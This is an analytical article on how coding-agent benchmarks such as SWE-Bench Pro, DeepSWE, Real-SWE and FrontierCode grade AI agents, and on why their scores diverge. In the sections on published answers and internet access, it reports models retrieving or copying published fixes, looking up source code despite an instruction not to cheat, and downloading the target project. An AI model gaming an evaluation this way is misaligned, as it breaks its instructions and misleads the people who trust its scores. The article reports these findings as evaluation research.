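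Yang and colleagues conclude that ProgramBench's limits did not hold the models back. Agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of runs, so a larger budget would not have helped in those runs. Opus 4.7 averaged 93 model calls and $3.81 per program. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 calls and $0.33, and typically wrote almost all its code in a single edit. On gotree, however, Opus 4.7 spent about 66 times its ProgramBench average.

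Feedback is probably the main reason for the difference. A MirrorCode agent can run the visible tests, see that some fail and keep working, much as ProjDevBench's agents could revise after a verdict from the judge. The visible tests also show which features matter and in how much detail. A ProgramBench agent has to choose the inputs and compare the outputs itself, and it gets no signal when it has missed a feature. In Snorkel AI's interview, Yang calls this a test of curiosity, because an agent that hasn't probed the program enough will fail however well it writes code. Nobody has yet run ProgramBench with some of its tests visible, which would show how much of the difference comes from hiding them.

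*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* suggests that agents fail because some tests cover behaviour they have no reasonable way to find. It gives the example of seqtk, a tool for biological sequence data, with two subcommands that appear in the tests but not in the documentation. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 programs and found no test that used an undocumented option or subcommand. Either the audit missed these subcommands or the two sides disagree about what counts as documentation. A program counts as solved only if every test passes, so one faulty test makes it unsolvable, and the highest possible score may be somewhat below 100%. But such faults would have to affect nearly every program to explain a score of zero, and undocumented commands can't explain why so few attempts passed even 95% of the tests.

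### What a model may remember

The targets in both benchmarks are open-source, so a model may have read the original code in training. Clark takes MirrorCode as a sign that agents can work out an unfamiliar program without seeing its source code, but this conclusion assumes that the model had not already seen that code in training.

Epoch AI screened the target programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI infers that memorisation was not the main factor in the results, but says it can't rule out that it contributed. This inference is reasonable, but the comparison is loose because an agent could fail on a harder program even if memorisation helped. Epoch AI also keeps three of the 25 programs private. This prevents developers from training models on those three tasks, but they may have trained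 on the programs' public code years ago.

In another check, Yang and colleagues required the models to write in a different language from the original's, so that copying code from memory would not work. Scores fell noticeably for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models and stayed about the same for the rest. The drop for the two Claude models could mean that they had been relying on memory, or that the rule kept them from using the language they write best. The rise for the GPT models suggests that the choice of language itself affects scores. Under this rule, 51% of the programs were written in Python, compared with 36% without it.

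The agents' code doesn't look copied, either. Among solutions that passed at least three quarters of the tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals, and the code was in three files rather than 15. However, a model can remember how a program works without remembering its text, and text comparisons like the one Ding and colleagues made for E2E-SWE can miss such memory. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) call it functional memorisation. They studied it by comparing two versions of an open model, Olmo-3-32B, only one of which had been trained on the code in question. Outside evaluators can't do the same for Claude or GPT, because they would need a version of the model trained without gotree.

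The most direct solution is to test agents on programs whose source has never been public. Until somebody does, the scores are best read as results on well-known open-source software.

### How far the results carry over to ordinary development

Yang and colleagues compare running the original program to asking a product manager what should happen when a user types a certain command. Unlike a product manager, the program gives immediate and consistent results, and the agent can run it thousands of times. In most projects, somebody has to decide what the program should do, and finds out partway through that some of those decisions were wrong. Neither benchmark includes that work. The results apply best to jobs that have an exact reference, such as moving an old program to a new language or replacing a tool whose source is lost.

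A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objected that most of the targets are collections of small standalone functions, with little architecture to get right. This describes gotree, with its 40-odd commands, quite well. It describes an interpreter or a configuration language such as pkl much less well, because the parts of such a program depend on one another. If a strict count confirms that Opus 4.7 completed pkl, the objection is much weaker.

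In other respects the benchmarks are harder than ordinary work, where a programmer would look things up and use existing libraries. Yang and colleagues tried allowing internet access with an instruction not to cheat. A panel of nine language models judged that the three stronger of the four models tested had cheated on 20% to 36% of programs, mostly by looking up the source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of programs. In one case, five judged that fetching the code from the hosting site SourceForge was cheating, while four judged that the rules forbade only GitHub. Blocking internet access prevented these lookups but made the task less realistic.

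A program can match the original's output and still be unpleasant to maintain. The ProgramBench agents' programs had 10% to 29% as many functions as the originals, and the functions were longer. In the Snorkel AI interview, Yang says that a model could score 80% on his benchmark with everything in single Python files, and that developers could reasonably ask for more.

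## Changing existing codebases, graded by hidden tests

In an existing codebase, an agent has to find the relevant code and change it without breaking anything else. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure this and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with larger changes. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July after finding that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. A repaired version came out in October. DeepSWE and Real-SWE, two other benchmarks from 2026, don't reuse public fixes. DeepSWE's tasks are newly written, and Real-SWE's come from private company code.

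### Faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The tasks follow SWE-bench's design, but the changes often span several files, and the agent also gets a list of requirements and the names of any new functions the code must provide. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In figures R&D World (2026) compiled in June, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0%, Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%.

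OpenAI's audit began with an automated filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents that could run the code then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers looked at each suspicious task, and 249 (34.1%) counted as broken based on their reviews. Some tests accepted only one implementation, and some instructions left out or misstated what the tests required, so correct work failed. Other tests didn't check the whole change, so incomplete work could pass.

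A model that scored 80% on this benchmark must have passed some of the broken tasks. Tasks with lenient tests are easy to pass, and a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code. The model could also have found or remembered the original fix.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 731 tasks. They work at Scale AI, which publishes the benchmark, and at Reflection AI. In the main round of the audit, a language model compared each instruction with the tests and the reference solution. Another model read the failed runs of four agent configurations and judged whether the agent or the task was at fault. The second method found 39 tasks that the first had missed, because some faults only show up when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution that fails the tests. Together the two methods flagged 200 tasks, and 23 software engineers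 spent 404 hours checking the flags. The engineers rejected quite a few, especially claims that an instruction gave away the solution. A final pass over the whole set led to edits in 340 more tasks, mostly to the files that control grading.

In the end Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, which leaves 642.

| Fault | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instruction doesn't mention | 119 | 22 | Correct work fails |
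| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct work fails |
| The instruction gives away part of the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 | The task is too easy |
| The tests leave part of the change unchecked | 1 | 33 | Incomplete work passes |
| The grading software or the container is faulty | 228 | 19 | Correct work fails |
| Other | 15 | 6 | |

A task for vuls, a security scanner, shows how small an unstated requirement can be. The agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac and, if it couldn't read an application's name, use the name of the application's folder. Two configurations followed this instruction and reported `Sample.app`. The hidden test accepted only `Sample`, because the original developer's code removes the `.app` ending. The instruction didn't mention removing it. No configuration had passed this task before the engineers added the missing detail. After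 they added it, all five systems in the follow-up comparison passed.

The repaired and removed tasks come to 480 of 731, or 66%, but this doesn't mean that two thirds of the old grades were wrong. For 223 tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, for instance so that the verifier ran only the relevant tests from the project's suite. Fifteen more tasks got new wording that fixed no fault. The three kinds of fault that match OpenAI's categories (unstated requirements, contradictions and unchecked changes) account for 190 tasks, or 26% of the benchmark, which is close to the share that OpenAI's agents judged broken.

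The engineers never changed a test to fit an instruction. If a test checked something a reader couldn't have known, they added it to the instruction, and if the test was faulty, they dropped the task. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote the change from the edited instruction alone. They kept the edit only if this blind re-implementation passed the hidden tests. Most benchmarks check only that the reference solution passes, which proves less because the same developers usually wrote both the solution and the tests. But a blind re-implementation can't reveal tests that are too lenient, because a correct solution passes those too.

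### Published answers and weak grading

GitHub hosts the real fixes for the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and until the revision, agents could retrieve them. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model, which they don't name, had copied the reference solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of those tasks, or about two thirds. The other 114 account for almost 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark.

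A few of those 114 could be chance failures on a second attempt. But Dan and colleagues report a similar result from a separate repair effort, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*. Blocking the leaks there turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes, an imbalance that chance alone is very unlikely to produce.

Models also differ in how often they look for the answer. In *DeepSWE*, a talk on the benchmark of that name, Shi (2026) reports on runs his team examined, many of them on SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 searched the project's history for the published fix in 25% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 18%. The Gemini models did so in about 1%, and the GPT models never did. Shi doesn't report how many of these searches succeeded. Still, a ranking on the original benchmark partly depended on how often models did this. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently,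 had dropped SWE-Bench Pro for this reason by the time of OpenAI's audit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

The tests originally ran in the same container where the agent had worked, so changes the agent had made outside its patch could affect the verdict. In V2, the evaluators apply the patch to a fresh copy of the project and run the tests there, which turned a handful of passes by Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight model Inkling into failures. During the run, the agent's container can connect only to the language model. This restriction matters even for the strongest models. With the network open, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 of those it downloaded the project it was supposed to change.

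Weak grading could lower scores too. In 44 runs on the old version, Opus 5 or GLM-5.3 edited a data file that the hidden tests also needed to change, so the verifier couldn't install the tests. At least some of these patches were correct. One of Opus 5's patches failed under the old verifier but passed unchanged under the new one.

### Scores after the repair

Dan and colleagues gave each configuration one 50-minute attempt at every task. They also picked out 51 difficult tasks as a "Hard split".

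| Model | Harness | All 642 tasks | Hard split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | mini-SWE-agent | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | mini-SWE-agent | 95.6% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.2% | 88.2% |
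| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex CLI | 92.4% | 86.3% |
| Inkling | mini-SWE-agent | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Opus 5 in Claude Code failed four of 642 tasks and Fable 5.1 failed six, so the benchmark can't rank the two. Attempts in Claude Code cost about $2.90 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's attempts in Codex CLI cost about $2.30. In a side experiment, changing the harness barely affected the pass rates of two out of three open-weight models.

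The 99.1% for Fable 5.1 isn't directly comparable with the 80.0% that Fable 5 scored in June, because the test changed along with the model. The engineers removed or repaired tasks that had marked correct work as failing, and the evaluators blocked access to the published answers, which should have lowered the score. The two figures don't show how much each change contributed.

The Hard split separates the weaker systems better, but one task is worth about 2 points, so Opus 5's lead over Fable 5.1 is only three tasks. A task qualified for the split if models from at least two of five families failed it. The engineers edited 39 of the 51 instructions after the tasks were selected, so some tasks may have qualified because their instructions were faulty and may not be especially hard now that those are fixed. The time limit also affects scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed only about 33 of the 642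 tasks, and 13 of those failures were among the 78 runs in which it hit the limit.

Dan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting off the network doesn't rule out memorisation, because the fixes were public before these models existed. Nearly every task is already solved, so comparing results on tasks a model may remember with results on tasks it can't would be more informative than raising the score by another point.

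### DeepSWE and its newly written tasks

One way to get such tasks is to write them from scratch. Datacurve, which makes training data for coding models, did this for DeepSWE, a benchmark released in May 2026. It has 113 tasks set in 91 active open-source projects. *MemTrace* (2026) counts 35 tasks in TypeScript, 34 each in Python and Go, and five each in JavaScript and Rust. Most projects contribute only one task, so an agent gains little from knowing a few popular codebases well.

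Many of the task authors maintain the project in question or contribute to it regularly. Each author invents a change that the project could plausibly want and writes an instruction, a reference solution and tests. Nobody submits the solution to the real project, so there is no published fix to find. One of the tasks, which *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* quotes, is to extend the slices of a small programming language called ABS with a step size, so that `value[start:end:step]` works on arrays and strings. (The article describes the code as private, but the projects are public and only the tasks are new.)

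According to Shi, the average instruction is 2,158 characters long, under half the length in SWE-Bench Pro, while the average reference solution has 668 lines, roughly five times as many. The instruction describes the goal and mostly leaves the agent to find the relevant files and plan the change. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* explains that the verifier is meant to accept any solution that behaves correctly, whatever its internal functions are named. Datacurve's own review found fewer wrong verdicts than in SWE-Bench Pro, but it measured how often the verifier disagreed with a language model acting as judge, which can also be wrong.

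The public leaderboard runs every model in mini-SWE-agent without internet access. According to Epoch AI, each configuration attempts all 113 tasks four times, and an attempt that runs out of time or context counts as a failure. Version 1.1, from June, grades the work in a separate clean container and removes later changes from the project's history.

VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.5 led at the launch with 70%, 16 points ahead of the next model. By November several models had passed that mark. LLM Reference's tracker, *DeepSWE 1.1*, lists 79.0% for Meta's Muse Wonder Full, 77.9% for Gemini 4 Argon and 74.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, each from a run by the model's own maker. Datacurve's leaderboard of 22 September lists GPT-6 Astra at 74.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8% and Kimi K3 at 68.5%. Only the three Datacurve scores come from the same evaluator and harness. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and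 Gemini 3.8 Flash equals a third of a task.

Shi also looked at why agents failed. In about two thirds of the Claude runs his team examined, the agent left out part of a multi-part request. For example, when asked to support both synchronous and asynchronous calls to a hook, it might write only the synchronous version. GPT models left out requirements least often. These observations date from mid-2026 and may not hold for newer models.

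He also found that SWE-Bench Pro's standard instructions told agents that the tests were taken care of and that they didn't need to write any. With those instructions, even GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 tended not to check their own work. DeepSWE's instructions don't mention writing tests, and GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 wrote them in most runs on that benchmark. The SWE-Bench Pro scores may therefore have understated how well the same models would do for a developer who didn't tell them to skip writing tests.

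Shi acknowledges that DeepSWE contains little debugging, where the difficulty is finding the cause, and little refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. His team compared mini-SWE-agent with commercial harnesses on ten SWE-Bench Pro tasks, which is too few to show whether it is a fair stand-in for them. DeepSWE scores therefore don't show how Claude Code or Codex CLI would do. Datacurve also has a business interest in a benchmark on which good training data seems to make a visible difference.

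The protection against leaked answers may also weaken over time. Datacurve publishes the tasks with their reference solutions, so models trained after May 2026 could have seen them. This doesn't prove that the newer scores are inflated, but leaked answers are harder to rule out for Fable 5.2 than for GPT-5.5.

Artificial Analysis replaced a subset of SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June. In October, it replaced DeepSWE with a benchmark that grades whether a maintainer would merge the agent's change, according to the version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

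### Real-SWE and private company code

The tasks in DeepSWE are new, but the projects around them are public, so their code may be in a model's training data. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark built on production code that the company licensed from other businesses. The codebases include those of an event-planning app with over 200,000 users and a consumer finance service that has processed more than 100,000 bank statements. The agent also has to work with the systems around the code, which can include databases, a cloud emulator, Slack or email, depending on the task.

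One task is to fix billing software that issues invoices without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service based on the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. The fixed software must use the test or live version of the tax service depending on the account, and put the rate, the tax and the total on the invoice. If the service rejects an address, the software must report the address without delaying the invoice. After the customer pays, it must file the sale with the tax service under the invoice number. Invoices between European companies must show both companies' VAT registrations. The agent is given all these requirements in a single paragraph, with no indication of where in the code any of the changes belong.

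Eight configurations each attempted ten tasks eight times, for 640 scored attempts. Claude Code with Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8% (31 of 80 attempts). Codex CLI with GPT-6 Astra scored 33.8% and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.8 Flash 31.2%. Grok 4.6 in Grok Build and Muse Spark 1.3 in Meta's Muse Code tied at 23.8%, and Codex CLI with the older GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%.

Ten tasks are very few, and repeating them helps less than the figure of 640 suggests. For n tasks with k attempts each and a pass rate of p, the standard error of the pass rate lies between

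√(p(1 − p) / (nk)) and √(p(1 − p) / n)

The smaller value applies if all the tasks are equally difficult for the agent. The larger applies if the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, in which case repeating the same tasks adds no information. With n = 10, k = 8 and p = 0.388, the two values are 5.4 and 15.4 points. As an estimate of its pass rate on other tasks of this kind, Claude Code's score therefore has a 95% margin of between 11 and 30 points in either direction. Comparisons between agents are somewhat safer because they all attempted the same tasks, but Claude Code's lead over Codex CLI with GPT-6 Astra comes from four attempts. If one agent always solves a task that another never solves, that task alone makes a difference of 10 points.

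Specific Labs has a commercial interest in the result. It has licensed private codebases and turned them into tests, which are worth more if agents that do well on public benchmarks struggle with them. This doesn't mean the scores are wrong, but the company chose the codebases and the tasks, and a different ten could have produced a very different figure.

### How 99% and 39% can both be correct

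Six models appear in both V2 and Real-SWE, and three of them are also on Datacurve's leaderboard for DeepSWE.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | DeepSWE 1.1 | Real-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | – | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 74.1% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 73.8% | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | – | 28.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 68.5% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | – | 16.2% |

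All six models score at least 60 points lower on Real-SWE than on V2. Some ran in a different harness on each benchmark, but scores fell just as steeply for Fable 5.1, which used Claude Code on both, and GPT-6 Astra, which used Codex CLI on both. The drop must therefore come mainly from the tasks and how they are graded.

The choice of tasks can change a score a lot, even within one benchmark. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 58.8% of V2's Hard split and about 98% of the other 591 tasks, with the same harness, time limit and grading. Real-SWE's ten tasks could resemble the harder tasks in V2. But difficulty also depends on the model. GPT-6 Astra beat Gemini 3.8 Flash by 31 points on the Hard split, but by only 0.3 points on DeepSWE and 2.6 on Real-SWE.

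The instructions also differ in how detailed they are. In V2, the engineers made sure that the instruction gave an agent enough information to learn everything the tests check. This can have a large effect, as the vuls task showed. Dan and colleagues examined 27 such repairs. Before the repairs, every configuration had failed 18 of the tasks, and afterwards all the frontier systems solved 15. Specific Labs says that its instructions are slightly underspecified, and requires only that an agent could reasonably discover whatever the verifier checks. Real-SWE is therefore closer to the situation of a developer who types a short request, while V2 measures how agents perform when the developer writes a complete specification. Expanding Real-SWE's ten instructions to state every requirement, then running the same agents again, could show how much this matters.

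Private conventions make discovery harder. A model was probably trained on much of the material in V2's public projects, including discussions of how their maintainers like things done. But it can't have learned from public sources how one company stores tax exemptions, so it has to work this out from the code, as a new employee would, but without being able to ask a colleague.

All-or-nothing grading then turns small weaknesses into low pass rates, as it does on ProgramBench. The invoice task has roughly ten requirements, and an agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each one would meet all ten in about 35% of attempts. So an agent could write mostly correct code on such tasks and still have a pass rate in the thirties, especially if it tends to drop parts of a long request, as Shi saw Claude models do.

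Some of the failures on Real-SWE may be due to faulty tasks rather than the agents. SWE-Bench Pro had human-written requirements from the start, and about 30% of its tasks were still broken. If three of Real-SWE's ten tasks had tests that rejected correct work, an agent that didn't cheat could score at most 70%. Outside auditors needed full access to SWE-Bench Pro's tasks to find their faults. Keeping Real-SWE's code private protects it from leaked answers but makes that kind of audit much harder.

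## Grading by what a maintainer would merge

Hidden tests check whether a patch works. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into it, also care whether the new code follows the project's conventions and whether anyone will be able to modify it in a year. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates how much stricter maintainers are than the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Three months after that study, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode, a benchmark that includes maintainers' standards in its score.

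### Maintainers review patches that passed the tests

METR hired four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for tasks from the maintainers' own projects, which supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests, and the other 31 served as a side check. The models, now old, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

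The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they would any pull request (a change submitted for review), and either accepted it or requested changes. METR didn't tell them who had written it. They couldn't run the tests, but they knew the patches had passed. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents, since a good pull request normally includes tests.

METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged long before, and the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. METR therefore counts a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score is 50%. Patches that failed the tests count as rejected.

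On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 points below the test scores, and METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points, and the maintainers' acceptance rates were only a third to a half of the pass rates. The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% baseline comes from only 47 human patches, which gives it a margin of about 13 points either way. METR's error figures don't include this margin. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the true baseline were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%.

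Some patches were rejected for breaking other code or not fixing the reported problem, rather than for style. The tests had missed these bugs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of these faulty patches among its passes. With Opus 4, many patches that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality, and Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models. In the side check of 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, the tests had rejected a valid fix on only one issue.

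The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable. They rated about 85% of the human fixes at 80% or better, so many of the rejected ones needed only small changes. When METR counted any patch above 80% as a success, the unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so strictness about final details explains part of the gap but not most of it.

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the last figure may reflect that reviewer more than the project. Because no two maintainers reviewed the same patch, the study can't separate strict reviewers from weak patches.

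Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about quality. For these reasons, METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. METR's data also leave it unclear whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' scores is growing. Across all five models, the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference is only weakly significant. It mostly disappears when METR leaves out GPT-5, the one model that did not hold the top score when it came out.

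### How FrontierCode scores a patch

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the benchmark. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 open-source projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The agent gets a short description, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the project's rules for testing and style. It has to infer the rest from the code.

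Each task has a rubric, a list of weighted items that the maintainer considers important. Several kinds of check decide whether a patch meets an item:

| What the item covers | How the grader checks it | The patch meets the item if |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Runs hidden tests | All the tests pass |
| Correct behaviour, where many designs are valid | A language model adapts the tests, or the code, so that names and wording match | The adapted tests pass |
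| No damage to other code; build and style rules | Runs a command | The command reports no error |
| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the original, unfixed code | They fail |
| Scope | Checks which files changed and by how much, sometimes with a language model | The change stays within the limits |
| Code quality | A language model compares the patch with a written criterion | The model's rating reaches a threshold |

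The agent's own tests must fail on the broken code, because a test that already passes there can't show that the fix works. Adapting the tests is meant to avoid the overly strict tests found in SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI explains that such tests arise because developers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one specific change.

The maintainer also marks every item as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker, or blocking criterion, is something that would stop the maintainer from merging the patch. It can concern correctness, but also speed or scope. The score of one attempt is

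score = 0, if the patch fails any blocker

score = 100 × (weight of the items met) / (weight of all items), otherwise

Here is an invented example. A web shop accepts the discount code `SPRING10` but not `spring10`, and the maintainer asks for a fix.

| Rubric item (invented) | Type | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden tests pass | Blocker | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| The project's existing tests still pass | Blocker | 20 | Yes | Yes |
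| Only the discount module and its tests change | Blocker | 10 | No | Yes |
| The fix reuses the project's function for lower-casing text | Non-blocker | 15 | Yes | No |
| The agent's new test fails on the old code | Non-blocker | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | | **0** | **85** |

Patch A passes every test and meets items worth 90 of the 100 points, but it also reformats the payment module, which is a blocker, so it scores zero. Patch B passes every test and clears every blocker, so it scores the full 85 points for the items it meets. Suppose the agent makes five attempts, three like A and two like B. On a benchmark that only ran the tests, the pass rate would be 100%. On FrontierCode, it would be 40%, because only two of the five attempts cleared every blocker, and the average score would be 34%.

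Real blockers can be just as narrow. One task, from the C++ project jsonschema, is to add a function `LOG_WARNING()` that prints "warning:" followed by the message, and to use it wherever the program prints a warning. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently called the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error stream. The output is the same either way, but if somebody later redirects `LOG_WARNING()` to a file, only the first line of each message would be written there. One of the blockers requires a single call for the whole message, so Opus 4.8 failed the task.

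### Two measures and three task sets

Cognition runs each model five times at every effort setting, averages the five runs, and publishes the result for the best setting. At launch, it reported results for three nested sets of tasks. Diamond has the 50 hardest, Main has the 100 hardest, and Extended has all 150.

Opus 4.8 led Diamond for one day in June 2026 with a score of 13.4%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 4.7%. Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, then announced that Claude Fable 5 had scored 29.3%.

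The 13.4% covers only the hardest third of the benchmark. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended, which works out to about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50. Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model at the time, was close to Opus 4.8 on the easiest 50 tasks, with about 79%, but far behind on the middle 50, with about 28%, and the hardest 50, with about 4%.

Reports on the benchmark sometimes mix up the sets. LLM Stats' *FrontierCode* describes Diamond as the hardest subset, then gives Fable 5's score as 0.463 without naming a set. That is the model's score on Main, according to figures Digital Applied (2026) took from the system card Anthropic published with the model.

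In the same figures, Fable 5 had a score of 29.3% and a pass rate of 30.2% on Diamond, Opus 4.8 had 13.4% and 14.5%, and GPT-5.5 had 5.7% and 6.4%. (GPT-5.5's score is lower than the 6.3% above, probably because these figures are all for one effort setting.) An attempt that fails a blocker adds nothing to either measure, so the average score of the patches that passed is the score divided by the pass rate, which is 97% for Fable 5, 92% for Opus 4.8 and 89% for GPT-5.5. Patches that pass the blockers usually meet nearly everything else too, and the non-blockers barely affect the ranking.

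Version 1.1 has only the Main and Extended sets. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, agents may use the internet, but a run scores zero if the agent consulted a source that contains the solution. The leading models are very close. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 1.3 points on Main, which is smaller than the standard error of a single score. By the formula given for Real-SWE, that error is 2 to 5 points for a score near 50% with 100 tasks and five attempts at each. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both did best at medium rather than higher effort, possibly because models that work longer also change more code than the scope limits allow.

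### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (27 October 2026) describes a harder set of tasks than version 1.1. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines, the codebases are 25% larger, and the tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. The tasks also come from more projects and now include security patches and performance work.

Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the instruction doesn't state but that an agent should be able to infer from it and from the code. For example, the instruction might describe a bug in one part of the program without mentioning that a closely related part has the same bug. An agent that fixes only the described bug follows the instruction literally but fails the criterion.

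The scores below are from Cognition. The harnesses are the ones LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* lists for version 1.1, and a dash means it lists none. Cognition presumably paired models and harnesses the same way for version 2.0.

| Model | Harness (version 1.1) | 1.1 Main | 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
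| Grok 4.7 | Grok Build | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | – | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| SWE-2 | Devin | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | mini-SWE-agent | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

On version 1.1, fewer than 11 points separate the first model from the last. On 2.0, the difference is almost 28.

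Adding blockers lowers scores even if each new one is no harder than the old ones. If a model clears each blocker independently and with the same probability, 43% more blockers turn a pass rate of p into p^1.43. The scores are close to the pass rates, so applying this formula to them predicts a drop from 54.6% to about 42% for Opus 5.5 and from 53.3% to about 41% for GPT-6 Astra. Both scored slightly higher than predicted, so the added blockers are enough to explain their losses. They are not enough to explain the loss for Kimi K3, which scored 17.7% against a predicted 31%. The larger changes and unstated requirements probably hurt the weaker models more. This calculation is rough because real failures cluster, but it suggests that individual criteria in the new tasks were not much harder for the two leading models.

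### Disagreement, grading errors and Cognition's own interest

Maintainers disagree about what is good enough, as METR's 68% shows. FrontierCode avoids some of this noise because the maintainer writes the standards in advance and every model is graded against the same ones. But these standards may be higher than the ones projects actually apply. The reference solution differs from the change the project merged in 80% of the tasks in version 2.0 and 60% in version 1.0. Some of these differences fix subtle faults in the merged changes, which might therefore have failed the rubric themselves. Scoring patches by experienced human contributors on the same rubrics would show how much of the gap to 100% is due to the agents rather than the strictness of the standards.

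FrontierCode also gives the same zero to a patch that needs one small fix and a patch that doesn't compile. In a real review, the maintainer of jsonschema could have asked for a single call to `LOG_WARNING()`, and the agent could probably have made the change in a minute. The score is therefore best read as the share of work that a maintainer could merge without asking for changes, and it shows little about how much effort those changes would take.

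The thoroughness criteria, like SWE-Bench Pro, can grade an agent on requirements that its instructions don't state. The engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro added the missing requirements to the instructions, while Cognition deliberately leaves out those an agent could infer. Both choices make sense, because nobody could have inferred that the vuls scanner should drop the `.app` ending, but a careful developer would look for a second copy of a bug. Many cases will fall in between, and deciding them requires a person to attempt the task without seeing the answer. Lu and colleagues at Cognition say that researchers did this for a random subset of the first version's tasks.

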